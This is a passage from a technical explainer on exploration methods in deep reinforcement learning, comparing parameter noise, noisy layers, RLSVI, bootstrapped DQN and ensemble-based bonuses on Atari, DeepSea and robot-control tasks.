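Plappert and colleagues argue that this makes comparisons with epsilon-greedy fair, since both methods use noise of similar magnitude, but the match is only rough. Suppose the unperturbed network gives two actions probabilities of 51% and 49%, and noise reverses them. The divergence is 0.0008, far below the target, but the agent picks a different action because it acts greedily on the perturbed network. If noise moves the probabilities from 95/5 to 75/25, the divergence is 0.14, nearly three times the target, but the agent picks the same action it would have without noise. Two agents with the same $\delta$ can therefore depart from their greedy policies at quite different rates.

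DQN's network estimates the value of each action, and noise in its weights can outweigh the small differences between those values. Suppose two actions are worth 10.0 and 10.1 in one state and 10.1 and 10.0 in another. If noise adds 0.3 to the first action's value in both states, the agent takes the first action in both. *Better exploration with parameter noise* (2017), an OpenAI post by the same researchers, reports that in early experiments noise in the value network sometimes made the agent repeat the same action. They therefore gave the network a second set of output layers, or head, trained to choose the action with the highest estimated value. They added noise only to that head, not to the layers that process the screen image.

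While preparing their code for release, they found that the second head was unnecessary. Perturbing the values directly worked about as well, probably because they had since changed how they rescaled the noise. They cite this as an example of how easily people working on reinforcement learning build workarounds for bugs they haven't noticed.

The Atari experiments kept a small amount of epsilon-greedy exploration ($\epsilon = 0.01$), which frees a perturbed policy that is stuck, for instance one that walks back and forth between two squares. With four actions, the agent takes a non-greedy action about once every 133 steps and has a 2% chance of going 500 steps without one.

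### How it did against action noise

Plappert and colleagues trained DQN on 21 Atari games with epsilon-greedy and with parameter noise, using 40 million frames per game and three random seeds. The epsilon-greedy baseline lowered $\epsilon$ from 1 to 0.1 over the first million steps. They also ran epsilon-greedy on the network with two heads, to check that the extra head did not cause any gain. They concluded that parameter noise often does better, especially in games that need consistent behaviour, such as Enduro and Freeway, and otherwise does about as well. Performance also usually began to improve much sooner with parameter noise.

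Their learning curves show scores from agents that were still exploring. The epsilon-greedy baseline was making random moves in up to 10% of its steps, while the parameter-noise agent made them in 1%, on top of its weight noise. When they tested the final policies with all exploration switched off, the gains were less consistent. Parameter noise won 8 games, epsilon-greedy won 11, and the two tied on 2. Seven of the wins for parameter noise were by 20% or more, while most of its losses were by a few percent.

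They compared both agents with evolution strategies, which score many perturbed policies on their total return and move the weights towards the better ones. They took the evolution strategies scores from published results by Tim Salimans and colleagues, whose agents were trained on 1,000 million frames.

| Game | Evolution strategies, 1,000 million frames | Epsilon-greedy DQN, 40 million frames | DQN with parameter noise, 40 million frames |
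|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 95 | 1,094 | 1,672.5 |
| Freeway | 31 | 32 | 31.5 |
| Frostbite | 370 | 250 | 1,310 |
| Breakout | 9.5 | 406 | 390.5 |
| Solaris | 2,090 | 720 | 400 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gain remains on Enduro when exploration is turned off, but not on Freeway. Any benefit from parameter noise on Freeway therefore came from faster learning or fewer random errors, not a better final policy. All three methods failed on Montezuma's Revenge, which Plappert and colleagues expect to need more sophisticated exploration.

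"Parameter Space Noise for Exploration" reports that DQN with parameter noise beat evolution strategies on 15 of 21 games with 25 times less data, though the scores it lists show 13 wins and 2 ties. Epsilon-greedy DQN did almost as well, with 12 wins and 2 ties, so most of the advantage must come from DQN learning from every step, whereas evolution strategies use only the total return of each episode.

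Parameter noise helped DDPG most clearly on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Agents with no noise, Gaussian action noise or Ornstein-Uhlenbeck action noise all soon settled on flipping onto their backs and wriggling forwards. The agent with parameter noise did the same at first, then learned a better way to move. OpenAI reports scores of about 3,000 with parameter noise and 1,500 with action noise after the same short training. Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise also persists from step to step, so persistence alone cannot explain the difference. It probably also mattered that the effect of parameter noise on actions depends on the robot's state. Parameter noise made little difference on the other standard control tasks, where the rewards were enough to guide even agents without noise to good policies.

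To make exploration matter, they changed five control tasks so that the agent gets no reward until it makes substantial progress, with episodes of 500 steps and five seeds. DDPG gave these results:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Swing a pole upright on a cart | Only parameter noise learned |
| Drive an underpowered car up a hill | Only parameter noise learned |
| Balance a double pendulum | Easy for every method, including no noise |
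| HalfCheetah, reward only past a set distance | Agents found the reward but never learned a successful policy from it |
| Steer a swimming robot to good targets and away from bad ones | Every method failed |

In the first two tasks, agents using action noise of any form never reached a state that gave a reward. In the HalfCheetah task, the agent explored successfully but failed to learn, a problem that better noise would not fix.

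### The chain problem

Plappert and colleagues also used the row of $N$ squares from the first section, varying $N$. They trained small networks for up to 2,000 episodes and counted a run as solved when the agent, with its noise off, earned the best possible return 100 consecutive times. Epsilon-greedy agents failed completely on rows of moderate length. Agents with parameter noise solved much longer rows and even beat bootstrapped DQN, which follows one of several value estimates for a whole episode.

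They warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the best policy is to go right in every square. If the best action varied from square to square, as in the previous section's swapped corridor, random weights would be less likely to produce the best policy.

The encoding of the squares also helps. As in an earlier experiment by Osband and colleagues, square $s$ is represented by $s$ ones followed by zeros, so that in a row of five squares the third is $(1,1,1,0,0)$. Suppose a linear policy with this input steps right if $w \cdot x > 0$, and all its weights are zero before the noise is added. On square 2 the agent adds up two noisy weights, on square 3 the same two plus one more, and so on. The sum changes only a little from one square to the next, so it tends to keep its sign. In a row of 20 squares, more than 12% of draws give a policy that goes right all the way from square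 2 to the end. If each square had its own weight instead, 18 independent weights would all need the right sign, which happens in 1 draw in 262,144.

Their network was not linear, so these odds don't apply to it exactly. But the same noise can appear to explore very well or very badly depending on how the designer numbers the squares.

### Learning how much noise to add

At about the same time, Fortunato, Azar and colleagues (2017), in *Noisy Networks for Exploration*, proposed letting training choose the size of the noise. An ordinary layer of a network computes $y = wx + b$ from its input $x$. In their noisy layer, output number $j$ is

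$$y_j = \sum_i (\mu_{ji} + \sigma_{ji}\,\varepsilon_{ji})\,x_i + (\mu_j + \sigma_j\,\varepsilon_j),$$

where the last bracket is the noisy bias, each $\varepsilon$ is a random number, and training adjusts both the means $\mu$ and the noise scales $\sigma$ by gradient descent. Every weight has its own scale, so the network can be noisy in one part and steady in another.

Drawing a separate random number for every weight and bias takes time. The DQN version draws one for each input and one for each output, and multiplies a transformed pair to get the noise for each weight. A layer with 512 inputs and 18 outputs then needs 530 random numbers instead of 9,234. Each $\sigma$ starts at $0.5/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the number of inputs. Dividing by $\sqrt{p}$ cancels the growth in the linear example, where more active inputs meant more noise.

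"Noisy Networks for Exploration" replaces epsilon-greedy with noisy layers in DQN and in Dueling DQN, which estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action. In A3C, noisy layers replace the entropy bonus. On 57 Atari games with three seeds, the median score rose from 83 to 123 for DQN, from 132 to 172 for Dueling DQN and from 80 to 94 for A3C. On this scale, a random player scores 0 and a human scores 100.

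"Noisy Networks for Exploration" introduces its method with the claim that one change to the weights can produce a consistent change in behaviour over many steps. How consistent the behaviour is depends on how long the agent keeps the same noise. The paper's agents draw new noise after every training update. Its DQN agent makes one update per action, so it uses each draw for only one action and may act differently if it returns to a state a moment later.

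A3C plays a short stretch of steps, called a rollout, before each update. Fortunato and colleagues hold the noise fixed for the whole rollout because A3C is on-policy, and its estimates are unbiased only if one policy produced the whole rollout. The original A3C used rollouts of five steps, and at that length the agent would go through 200 perturbed policies in an episode of 1,000 steps.

In the plain corridor, suppose that noise on a shared weight sends an untrained agent left in every cell or right in every cell. If the agent draws the noise once per episode, it reaches the prize in half of its episodes. If it redraws the noise every five steps, as in A3C, both draws must send it towards the prize, so it gets there in a quarter of its episodes. If it redraws at every step, as in DQN, its chance is back to 1 in 1,024.

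So commitment cannot explain the gain in DQN's scores. The noise depends on the state and tends to change the agent's choice where estimated values are close together, whereas epsilon-greedy makes random moves at the same rate everywhere. Fortunato and colleagues suggest that the noise may also help the training process itself, and they say that separating this effect from exploration needs more analysis.

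### Why learned noise can disappear

DQN's training rewards accurate predictions and does not reward exploration. Take a single weight with mean $\mu$ and noise scale $\sigma$, an input $x$ and a target value $y$. Averaged over the noise $\varepsilon$, the squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - (\mu + \sigma\varepsilon)x)^2\big] = (y - \mu x)^2 + \sigma^2x^2.$$

The noise adds $\sigma^2x^2$ to the error, and gradient descent reduces this term by shrinking $\sigma$. The term doesn't depend on the target, so the gradient that shrinks $\sigma$ is the same whether the agent has found the best reward in the game or has found nothing.

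Fortunato and colleagues expected that training might push the noise to zero for a similar reason, and tracked its average size in five games. In the last layer, it fell in all five. In the layer before that, it fell in Pong and Beam Rider and rose in the other three. Noise in an earlier layer passes through further calculations, so the simple formula doesn't cover it. The pattern also varied between games and sometimes between runs of the same game. *Quantum Control based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which used noisy layers on a physics problem, reports that the learned noise gradually shrank in most cases.

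Action noise can disappear in the same way. Rückstieß, Sehnke and colleagues point out that if the best policy is deterministic and training adjusts the size of the action noise, the noise soon shrinks and exploration stops. They suggest lowering the noise slowly by hand instead.

### Later tests, and why epsilon-greedy survived

*Rainbow* (2017) combined six improvements to DQN, including noisy layers, and then removed each one in turn. Replacing the noisy layers with epsilon-greedy exploration lowered the median score. Performance fell sharply in several games and rose slightly in others.

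*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) compared exploration methods, mainly ones that give the agent extra reward for visiting unfamiliar states. All used the same agent, a simplified Rainbow, for 200 million frames. Noisy layers matched and sometimes beat epsilon-greedy on easy games, and they gave the most consistent results over the whole study, but they helped little on Montezuma's Revenge. Epsilon-greedy was competitive with every method on most of the hard games. Its $\epsilon$ fell to 0.01 in this study, compared with 0.1 in the original DQN, and this better-tuned baseline may partly explain why noisy layers gained so little.

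Newer agents differ in whether they use noisy layers. The agent in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), which learns Atari games from very little data, does not. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, the layers did not help, and the extra copies of the network used memory and slowed training.

Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond The Rainbow*, kept noisy layers but found that they were not enough on their own. In the basketball game Double Dunk, their agent scored 0 with noisy layers alone and 23 when they added epsilon-greedy. The original Rainbow, which explored only through noisy layers, scored at best −0.3, while a version without them, from Google's Dopamine code library, scored 22. Fortunato and colleagues had also found that noisy layers cut Dueling DQN's score on this game from 17 to 1.

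Epsilon-greedy hurt performance in BattleZone and Phoenix, where the agent plays very precisely. Clark and colleagues tested a trained agent in Phoenix, and it scored 330,000 with no random actions, 194,000 when 1% of its actions were random, and 94,000 at 3%. They chose to use both epsilon-greedy and weight noise for the first 100 million frames, then turn epsilon-greedy off.

No single result here would persuade a programmer to remove epsilon-greedy from a working codebase. Epsilon-greedy needs no change to the network, while noisy layers have twice as many weights as ordinary ones. Adaptive parameter noise needs layer normalisation, a perturbed copy of the network and a routine that measures distances between policies. Weight noise improves the average score on Atari, but the gain varies greatly between games and the hardest ones remain unsolved. Results are better in robot control, where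 noise that lasts an episode has consistently matched or beaten action noise, according to *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026). Researchers have recently begun to try weight noise on language models too, for example in *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (2026).

### Signs that the noise is not working

Parameter noise can fail without any error message, and the score alone may not reveal the cause. A few measurements during training usually do.

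- **The noise is too small to change any actions.** The agent then plays nearly the same episode each time. The program can take a batch of stored states, draw a perturbation, and count how often the perturbed and unperturbed policies choose different actions. This is a better check than the distance in the adaptive rule, which can be large when no action has changed. If the count is near zero over many draws, the agent's only exploration comes from its remaining $\epsilon$.

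- **The noise breaks the policy.** Episodes with noise score far below episodes without it, or the agent repeats one action, as OpenAI's early version did. Tasks that need precise balance are the most exposed. Plappert and colleagues found their results on two pendulum tasks hard to read because a small change in the policy easily ruined it. Even a policy that has succeeded can go wrong this way. When Rückstieß, Felder and Schmidhuber combined their method with a more advanced learning algorithm, it found a way to catch the ball in 93% of runs, but continued exploration often made it lose the policy again.

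- **The learned noise vanishes.** The program can log the average size of $\sigma$ in each layer. If the last layer's noise falls steadily while the agent has yet to find a reward, the agent is about to stop exploring. A minimum value for $\sigma$ or a small $\epsilon$ guards against this.

Weight noise can also do less damage than action noise because it concentrates errors in a few episodes. As calculated in the section on epsilon-greedy, an agent with a 1% chance of a fatal random move at each of 50 dangerous steps survives 61% of its episodes. If all 50 steps happen in the same state and the agent draws weight noise once per episode, it takes the same action on every visit, so it faces the 1% risk only once and survives 99% of its episodes. This advantage disappears if the 50 steps happen in different states and the noise affects each one separately.

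## Acting on one sampled value function per episode

Parameter noise disturbs every weight by a similar amount, whether the weight matters in states the agent has visited often or in states it has never reached. In another family of methods, before each episode the agent draws one action-value function that is plausible given its data, and acts greedily on it until the episode ends. The sampled values barely differ between draws where the agent has plenty of data, and vary widely where it has little.

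### Deep exploration

These methods aim at deep exploration, which means choosing actions for what they let the agent learn several steps later. The deep-sea task shows why this matters, because the agent reaches the chest, which holds either treasure or a bomb, only by moving right at every step, and each move right carries a small penalty. In the full version, Osband and colleagues also vary the effect of the two buttons from cell to cell, as in the swapped corridor, so the agent has to learn in each cell which button moves it right.

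Osband and colleagues call exploration myopic when an agent explores only if the very next step will teach it something. In the top left cell, a myopic agent tries a button and learns which one goes right. From then on, going right from that cell brings a penalty and reveals nothing new about the cell, so the agent stops doing it and never sees the chest. An agent that explores deeply accepts the penalty for crossing cells it already knows in order to reach one it doesn't know.

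The table applies their analysis to a grid with 50 rows.

| How the agent explores | Episodes needed to learn the best policy |
|---|---|
| Goes right whenever it knows how, until it has opened the chest | 25.5 on average |
| Assumes the chest holds treasure until it has seen otherwise | At most 50 |
| Draws "treasure" or "bomb" at random before each episode | At most about 100 on average |
| Moves at random | About $10^{15}$ |
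| Explores myopically or not at all | Probably never learns it |

The agent in the first row uses a rule written for this one task. Optimism, in the second row, is a general principle, but the most optimistic values that still fit the data are hard to compute in large tasks. Random draws are easier to compute, but they take up to twice as long here because half of them are "bomb" and the agent then stays away from the chest.

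### Posterior sampling

The idea of acting on a random draw from one's beliefs goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson. It is simplest in a bandit, a task such as choosing among slot machines, where each action gives its reward immediately and has no effect on what comes later.

Suppose machine A is known to win 60% of the time. Machine B is untested, and the agent considers every winning rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. Before each play, the agent draws one winning rate for B from its current beliefs and plays B if that rate is above 60%. At first this happens 40% of the time. If B loses, low rates become more likely and the chance of playing B falls to 16%. After two losses it is 6.4%, and after five it is 0.4%. If B instead wins its first play, the chance rises from 40% to 64%. Epsilon-greedy at $\epsilon = 0.1$ would still play B 5% of the time after a thousand losses.

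The method is called posterior sampling because statisticians call the updated beliefs the posterior. In a task with many steps, the agent has to draw a hypothesis about the whole task, including where every action leads and what reward it gives. It works out the best policy for that hypothetical task, follows it for an episode and updates its beliefs.

Unlike in the bandit, it matters how long the agent keeps a draw. Suppose a deep-sea grid has 10 rows, and the agent knows what every button does but not what the chest holds. If it draws "treasure" or "bomb" once per episode, it opens the chest in half of its episodes. If it draws again at every step, it turns left the first time it draws "bomb", and can then no longer reach the chest. It needs ten "treasure" draws in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The redrawing agent has the same beliefs and samples from them correctly, but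 it explores no better than an agent that tosses a coin at every step. According to Osband and colleagues, the only earlier work to explore with random value functions was a 1998 algorithm by Dearden, Friedman and Russell, which redrew them at every step and so did not explore deeply.

### Randomised least-squares value iteration

Sampling and solving a complete hypothetical task before each episode is impractical when the task is large. Randomised least-squares value iteration (RLSVI), which Osband and colleagues described in 2014, samples the action values directly instead. It does this by fitting a model to noisy copies of the data, which can be a way of sampling from the posterior.

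Suppose an agent has tried an action $n$ times and received $y_1, \dots, y_n$. It believed beforehand that the action's average reward was a draw from $\mathcal{N}(0, \beta)$, and the individual rewards scatter around the average with the same variance $\beta$. The agent adds a fresh random number $w_i$ from $\mathcal{N}(0,\beta)$ to each reward, invents one extra reward $w_0$ from the same distribution, and averages everything:

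$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n+1}\Big(w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i + w_i)\Big).$$

The result is an exact draw from the posterior, which has variance $\beta/(n+1)$. With $\beta = 1$, draws for an untried action have a standard deviation of 1, and draws for an action the agent has tried 99 times have a standard deviation of 0.1. The same trick is exact for linear regression with any number of weights. RLSVI applies it to action values:

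1. Take every stored step and add an independent Gaussian number to its reward. Also draw a random prior value for each state and action, to stand in for missing data.
2. Refit the action values, working backwards from the end of the episode. At the last step, the target for each stored action is its noisy reward. At earlier steps, it is the noisy reward plus the highest refitted value in the next state.
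3. Play one episode, always taking the action with the highest refitted value.
4. Store the new steps, throw the noise away and start again.

If the agent keeps a separate value for each state and action at each step $h$, then apart from a slight pull towards the prior, the refitted values satisfy

$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \hat R_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P_h(s'|s,a) \max_{a'} \hat Q_{h+1}(s',a') + w, \qquad w \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(0, \frac{\beta}{n+1}\Big).$$

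$\hat R$ and $\hat P$ are the average reward and the frequencies of next states in the agent's data, and $n$ is the number of times it has taken action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. The method calculates values backward in the ordinary way but adds noise that shrinks as $n$ grows.

### How a lucky guess becomes a plan

The backward calculation turns a random guess about the value of one distant action into a route to that action. Suppose an agent in the 10-step corridor has learned every cell well, and has learned that the left end gives a reward of 0.3, but has never taken the final step to the right-hand end. With $\beta = 1$, it draws its value for that step from $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$.

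If the draw is 0.8, the cell next to the right-hand end is worth 0.8, because the refit uses the best action there. The cell before it leads to that cell, so it is worth 0.8 too, and the same holds for each cell back to the middle. In the middle, going right is worth 0.8 and going left 0.3, so the agent walks right for ten steps and finds out what is at the right-hand end. If the draw is 0.1, going left looks better, and the agent collects the 0.3.

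The draw exceeds 0.3 in 38% of episodes. If the right-hand end gives no reward, this falls to 34% after one visit, 16% after ten and 0.13% after a hundred. The agent therefore takes the detour less and less often without anyone lowering an exploration rate.

The noise must also stay fixed while the value function is being computed. Some versions of RLSVI pass over the same data many times to look further ahead, and Osband and colleagues point out that every pass must use the same random numbers. With fresh noise in each pass, the value of the untried step would be high in some passes and low in others. These highs and lows would partly cancel as the values were carried back to the starting state, so the agent would seldom have a reason to head for that step.

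### What the data add to weight noise

In the swapped corridor, weight noise that does not depend on the wiring finds the prize in 1 of 1,024 episodes on average, whereas a posterior sampler misses it in at most 20 episodes in total. Before each episode, the sampler draws an end for the prize and a wiring for every untested cell, keeps the wiring it has already observed, and heads for the end it drew. The agent can miss the prize in only two ways. It may press the wrong button in an untested cell, which reveals that cell's wiring. This can happen at most 19 times, because it presses buttons in only 19 cells. Or it may walk to the empty end, which can happen only once, because the prize must then be at the other end.

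An agent using RLSVI never again tries an action that it knows leads the wrong way, whereas weight noise of fixed size can keep reversing choices after the data have shown which action is better. Training can shrink learned noise before the agent has explored enough, but RLSVI's noise shrinks only for the actions that the agent tries.

In one deep-sea experiment, Osband and colleagues made the same action move the agent right in every cell. A neural network's random initial weights could then happen to produce the best policy without any learning. When the action that moves right varies randomly between cells, the network has to learn it for each cell, so this version is a better test of exploration.

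### What the regret bounds guarantee

For RLSVI with a separate value for each state and action, Osband and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{SAHL},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $A$ the number of actions and $L$ the number of episodes. $S$ counts pairs of a state and a time step, so a square that the agent can occupy at ten different steps counts ten times. Since the total grows with $\sqrt{L}$, the average regret per episode falls to a tenth when the agent plays a hundred times as many episodes. No term grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

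The bound is loose for short tasks. A deep-sea grid with $N$ rows has $H = N$, $S = N^2$ and $A = 2$. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound guarantees an average regret below 0.5 after $8N^5$ episodes. For 20 rows that is 25.6 million episodes, while random moves find the chest in about a million. For 50 rows it is 2.5 billion, compared with $10^{15}$ for random moves. In experiments with linear value functions that could represent the right answer, learning time grew only as about the square of $N$.

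The proof splits the regret in an episode into two parts. The first is the amount by which the sampled values underestimate what the best policy can earn. Osband and colleagues show that this part is zero or less on average if the noise is at least as spread out as the agent's true uncertainty. The second is the error in the sampled values along the path the agent takes. Whenever that error is large, the agent has just collected data where its values were wrong, so the error cannot stay large for long.

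Their guarantee is an average over tasks whose transition probabilities come from a particular random distribution. That distribution will hardly ever produce a task like deep-sea, where a single sequence of moves leads to the reward. Russo (2019), in *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, removed the average and proved that on every task with rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret is at most of order

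$$H^3 S^{3/2}\sqrt{AK},$$

again without logarithms. Here $K$ is the number of episodes and $S$ counts each state once. In the same notation, this is larger than the average-case bound by a factor of $H$ times the number of states. Russo suspects that a factor of $S$ comes from the method of proof, and the proof itself shows that each draw has a reasonable chance of being optimistic.

Neither result covers neural networks, and in practice designers use less noise than the proofs require. In their deep-sea experiments with tables of values, Osband and colleagues used a variance 75 times smaller than their theorem assumes. With that variance, on a grid of 10 rows, RLSVI had less regret than UCRL2, a well-known optimistic algorithm, but more than full posterior sampling.

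### Bootstrapped DQN

RLSVI refits its values to all past data before every episode, which is too slow for a large network. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, instead train several sets of values side by side. Their network has the usual layers for processing the screen, followed by 10 separate heads, each with its own estimate of every action's value. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one head at random and always takes the action with the highest value under that head until the episode ends. All the heads can learn from the episode.

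The name comes from the bootstrap, a statistical method for measuring uncertainty by resampling the data. Suppose an action has given a reward of 0 once and 1 once. Drawing two rewards at random, with replacement, gives an average of 0 a quarter of the time, 1 a quarter of the time and 0.5 otherwise. With 100 rewards of each kind, most averages of 200 draws would fall within a few hundredths of 0.5. Heads trained on different samples of the data therefore disagree most where data is scarce. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, does not have this property. Osband and colleagues found that when a large network trains for long enough on widely scattered data, all its dropout variants settle near the average.

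Each head also learns from its own targets. DQN computes the value of the next state with an older copy of the network, and here every head has its own older copy. If a head overrates an untried action, its estimates for earlier states also rise, until its greedy policy leads it to try the action. So no head has to start with the right policy, which would be exponentially unlikely on a long chain.

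They tested this on the row of squares with a tiny reward at the left end and a large one at the right, giving each agent 2,000 episodes. Bootstrapped DQN learned on long rows. Ordinary DQN did not, and neither did an agent that followed a majority vote of the heads or one identical to bootstrapped DQN except that it picked a new head at every step. The input favoured generalisation across squares, as in the experiments by Plappert and colleagues. When each square had its own input, bootstrapped DQN still learned in eight of ten runs.

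On 49 Atari games, bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30% faster than DQN on average, though its peak performance was roughly the same. Averaged over 14 games, it scored 0.62 on a measure of the reward collected during the first 20 million frames, compared with 0.29 for DQN and 0.37 for the best of an earlier group of exploration methods. Using ten heads added less than 20% to the running time.

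Results on hard games were less encouraging. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent reached the first key after 20 million frames but failed to learn from the experience, while DQN saw no reward in 200 million frames. In Frostbite, the agent reached the second level much sooner than DQN, but its performance then collapsed because training was unstable. Osband and colleagues note that in many Atari games small rewards always lead toward good play, which may be why epsilon-greedy does so well there.

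Their Atari agent trained every head on all the data, which worked as well as resampling and saved computation. The heads therefore differed only because they started from different random weights.

### Randomised prior functions

Random starting weights are an unreliable source of disagreement between the heads. Until the agent finds a reward, every stored step has a reward of zero, so every resample contains only zero rewards. Training can then push all the heads to predict a value of zero for every action in every state, including actions the agent has never tried. RLSVI prevents this with a random prior value, and an ensemble of networks needs something equivalent.

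Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn of "alarming shortcomings" in existing ways of estimating uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, and propose adding a fixed random function to each member of the ensemble:

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + c\,p_k(s,a).$$

Training adjusts the network $f_k$ and never touches $p_k$, which keeps its random initial weights. The constant $c$ sets how strong the prior is.

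Suppose $c = 1$ and, for one member, $p_k$ is $-0.4$ for an action that the agent has tried many times without reward and $0.7$ for one it has never tried. Training drives $f_k$ to $0.4$ for the first action, so the total $f_k + p_k$ is zero, which is correct. The second action has no data, so its total stays near $0.7$ unless training on similar states also changes $f_k$ for that action. Other members have different priors, so their totals match for the first action but differ for the second.

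Osband and colleagues used this design for their later experiments with neural networks. On a deep-sea grid of 25 rows, results stopped improving once the ensemble had about 20 members. They also tested a cart that must swing a hanging pole upright, with a small penalty for every push and a reward only when the pole is balanced near the middle. Epsilon-greedy DQN learned to stay still, no matter how slowly they lowered $\epsilon$. An ensemble of 20 learned to swing the pole up and balance it.

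### Doubts about the draws

These ensembles imitate posterior sampling but do not sample from a true posterior. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the observed data under each hypothesis, and as Russo points out, a value function does not determine this. An action with a value of 0.5 may always give a reward of 0.5, or it may give 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and the two cases produce different data. The proofs for RLSVI in small tasks avoid this problem because they only require its draws to be spread widely enough. Nobody has shown that deep ensembles meet this condition. Even exact posterior sampling is not always the best strategy, since in some tasks an agent can learn much faster by choosing actions for the information they provide.

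A small ensemble also offers few plans. If only 1 in 10 random draws would rate some untried action highly enough for the agent to pursue it, there is a 35% chance that none of 10 heads does, and a 12% chance with 20. RLSVI draws again before the next episode, but an ensemble's heads change only through training. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, cite work by Janz and co-authors on "successor uncertainties" as evidence that bootstrapped DQN needs a large ensemble. Sharing layers reduces the computation needed for extra heads, but it also makes the heads more alike.

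The prior can also disrupt learning. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, show that training $f_k$ on top of a fixed prior amounts to ordinary learning with an altered reward. With $c = 1$ it is

$$\tilde r = r + \gamma\,p_k(s',a') - p_k(s,a).$$

If a step has no reward, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the prior is 0.7 in the current state and $-0.4$ in the next, the network trains on a reward of about $-1.1$. The extra terms cancel over a long enough run of steps, but they act as noise until the network has learned them. They also found that ensembles, with or without priors from ordinary random networks, can be overconfident about inputs that lie between clusters of data.

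### Bonuses instead of draws

Both 2026 papers use an ensemble to measure uncertainty, but neither samples a member to follow. Their agents instead add the uncertainty to the estimated value as a bonus and choose actions based on the total, which is the optimistic strategy from the deep-sea table.

In the method of Wahab and colleagues, called VBE, the agent creates several fixed random value functions $f_i$ and trains a network $\hat f_i$ to predict each one. The bonus for an action is the largest prediction error, $\max_i |\hat f_i(s,a) - f_i(s,a)|$. The networks do not learn $f_i$ directly. They learn it as if it were the value of a task with rewards

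$$r_i = f_i(s,a) - \gamma f_i(s',a').$$

For example, if $f_i$ is 0.7 now and 0.5 at the next step, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward is 0.25, because $0.25 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. With this kind of learning, a state's error cannot settle at zero while the next state's error is large. Bonuses therefore stay high along a route that leads somewhere unfamiliar. They are also high for actions the agent has never taken, unlike bonuses added to the reward after the agent has visited a state.

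DEVOTE, an algorithm by Diaz-Bone and colleagues, uses similar components. It learns the task's value and the uncertainty with separate networks, so that the prior does not disturb the reward signal. It replaces the usual random-network prior with one that varies smoothly over a chosen distance. It also regularly moves the weights of the exploring parts of the network partway back towards random values, because those parts gradually lose the ability to learn.

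The table compares each method with ensembles that have random priors and follow one member per episode. In the tests marked "no reward", the agents explore without a goal and are scored on how much of the task they visit.

| Test | Following one random member | Acting on bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSea, 30 and 35 rows, no reward (Wahab and colleagues) | Visits all states | Visits all states |
| DeepSea, larger grids up to 50 rows, no reward (Wahab and colleagues) | Misses some states | Visits all states |
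| Six Atari games, 25 million steps (Wahab and colleagues) | Lower score on all six | Higher score on all six |
| DeepSea, 50 rows, no reward (Diaz-Bone and colleagues) | Little benefit | Matches the best rival |
| Spiral maze, no reward (Diaz-Bone and colleagues) | Good coverage | Best coverage |
| Simulated cheetah, no reward (Diaz-Bone and colleagues) | Little benefit | Best coverage |
| Four-legged robot in a maze, and a robot that picks up and places objects (Diaz-Bone and colleagues) | Lower return | Highest return |

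DeepSea is the name of the deep-sea task in the Behaviour Suite, a 2020 collection of test tasks. With 50 rows it has 1,275 reachable states, and Wahab and colleagues gave each agent 10,000 episodes. VBE visited them all with a single random function, while bootstrapped DQN did not, even with 20 members. This looks worse for sampling than the earlier results of Osband and colleagues, whose ensembles of 20 coped with grids of up to 50 rows. Part of the gap may come from the measure, since an agent can find the treasure without visiting every square. When Wahab and colleagues put the reward back and used linear value functions, bootstrapped DQN did slightly better than VBE.

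On Atari, VBE's advantage over bootstrapped DQN does not extend to other exploration methods. Random network distillation, which rewards the agent for reaching screens that a network predicts badly, did about as well as VBE on Breakout, Pong and Q*bert and slightly better on Pitfall. None of the methods did well on Private Eye. Each agent had three runs per game, and all used a bonus or prior scale of 10. By the altered-reward formula, this scale gives the noise in bootstrapped DQN's training targets 100 times the variance it would have at a scale of 1, so a weaker prior might have narrowed the gap with VBE. Diaz-Bone and colleagues did not test Atari.

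The comparisons also don't isolate the choice between drawing a sample and adding a bonus, because DEVOTE differs from the sampling method it is compared with in its prior, training objective and resets too. Another result from Wahab and colleagues suggests that the random draw sometimes matters less than the prior. They gave ordinary DQN a single fixed prior and no ensemble, and it performed about as well as bootstrapped DQN on three of four small tasks, failing only on DeepSea. They also had to reverse the input of one of those tasks, in which a fish swims upriver, because randomly initialised networks tended to give higher values to larger inputs. In the standard version, this made the correct direction look better from the start, which inflated the results of bootstrapped DQN in particular.

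Sampling a value function still has one advantage over bonuses when a program plays many copies of a game at once, because the program can follow a different member of the ensemble in each copy. If the copies share one set of bonuses and see the same states, the program heads for the same place in all of them until training changes the bonuses.

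## What it costs to learn from each kind of exploration

Exploration only produces episodes, and the agent still has to learn better weights from them. An agent that explores with weight noise can learn from every step of its episodes, as DQN does, or only from their final scores. In a less usual combination, Gan's *Iterative RandOpt* searches over weights for good candidates and then trains one model to imitate them step by step.

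### Learning from the final score

Evolution strategies treat an episode as a test of one set of weights. A common version repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random direction $u$ of length 1 in weight space.
2. Play one episode with weights $\theta + \delta u$ and one with $\theta - \delta u$, where $\delta$ is a small number, and record the returns $R^+$ and $R^-$.
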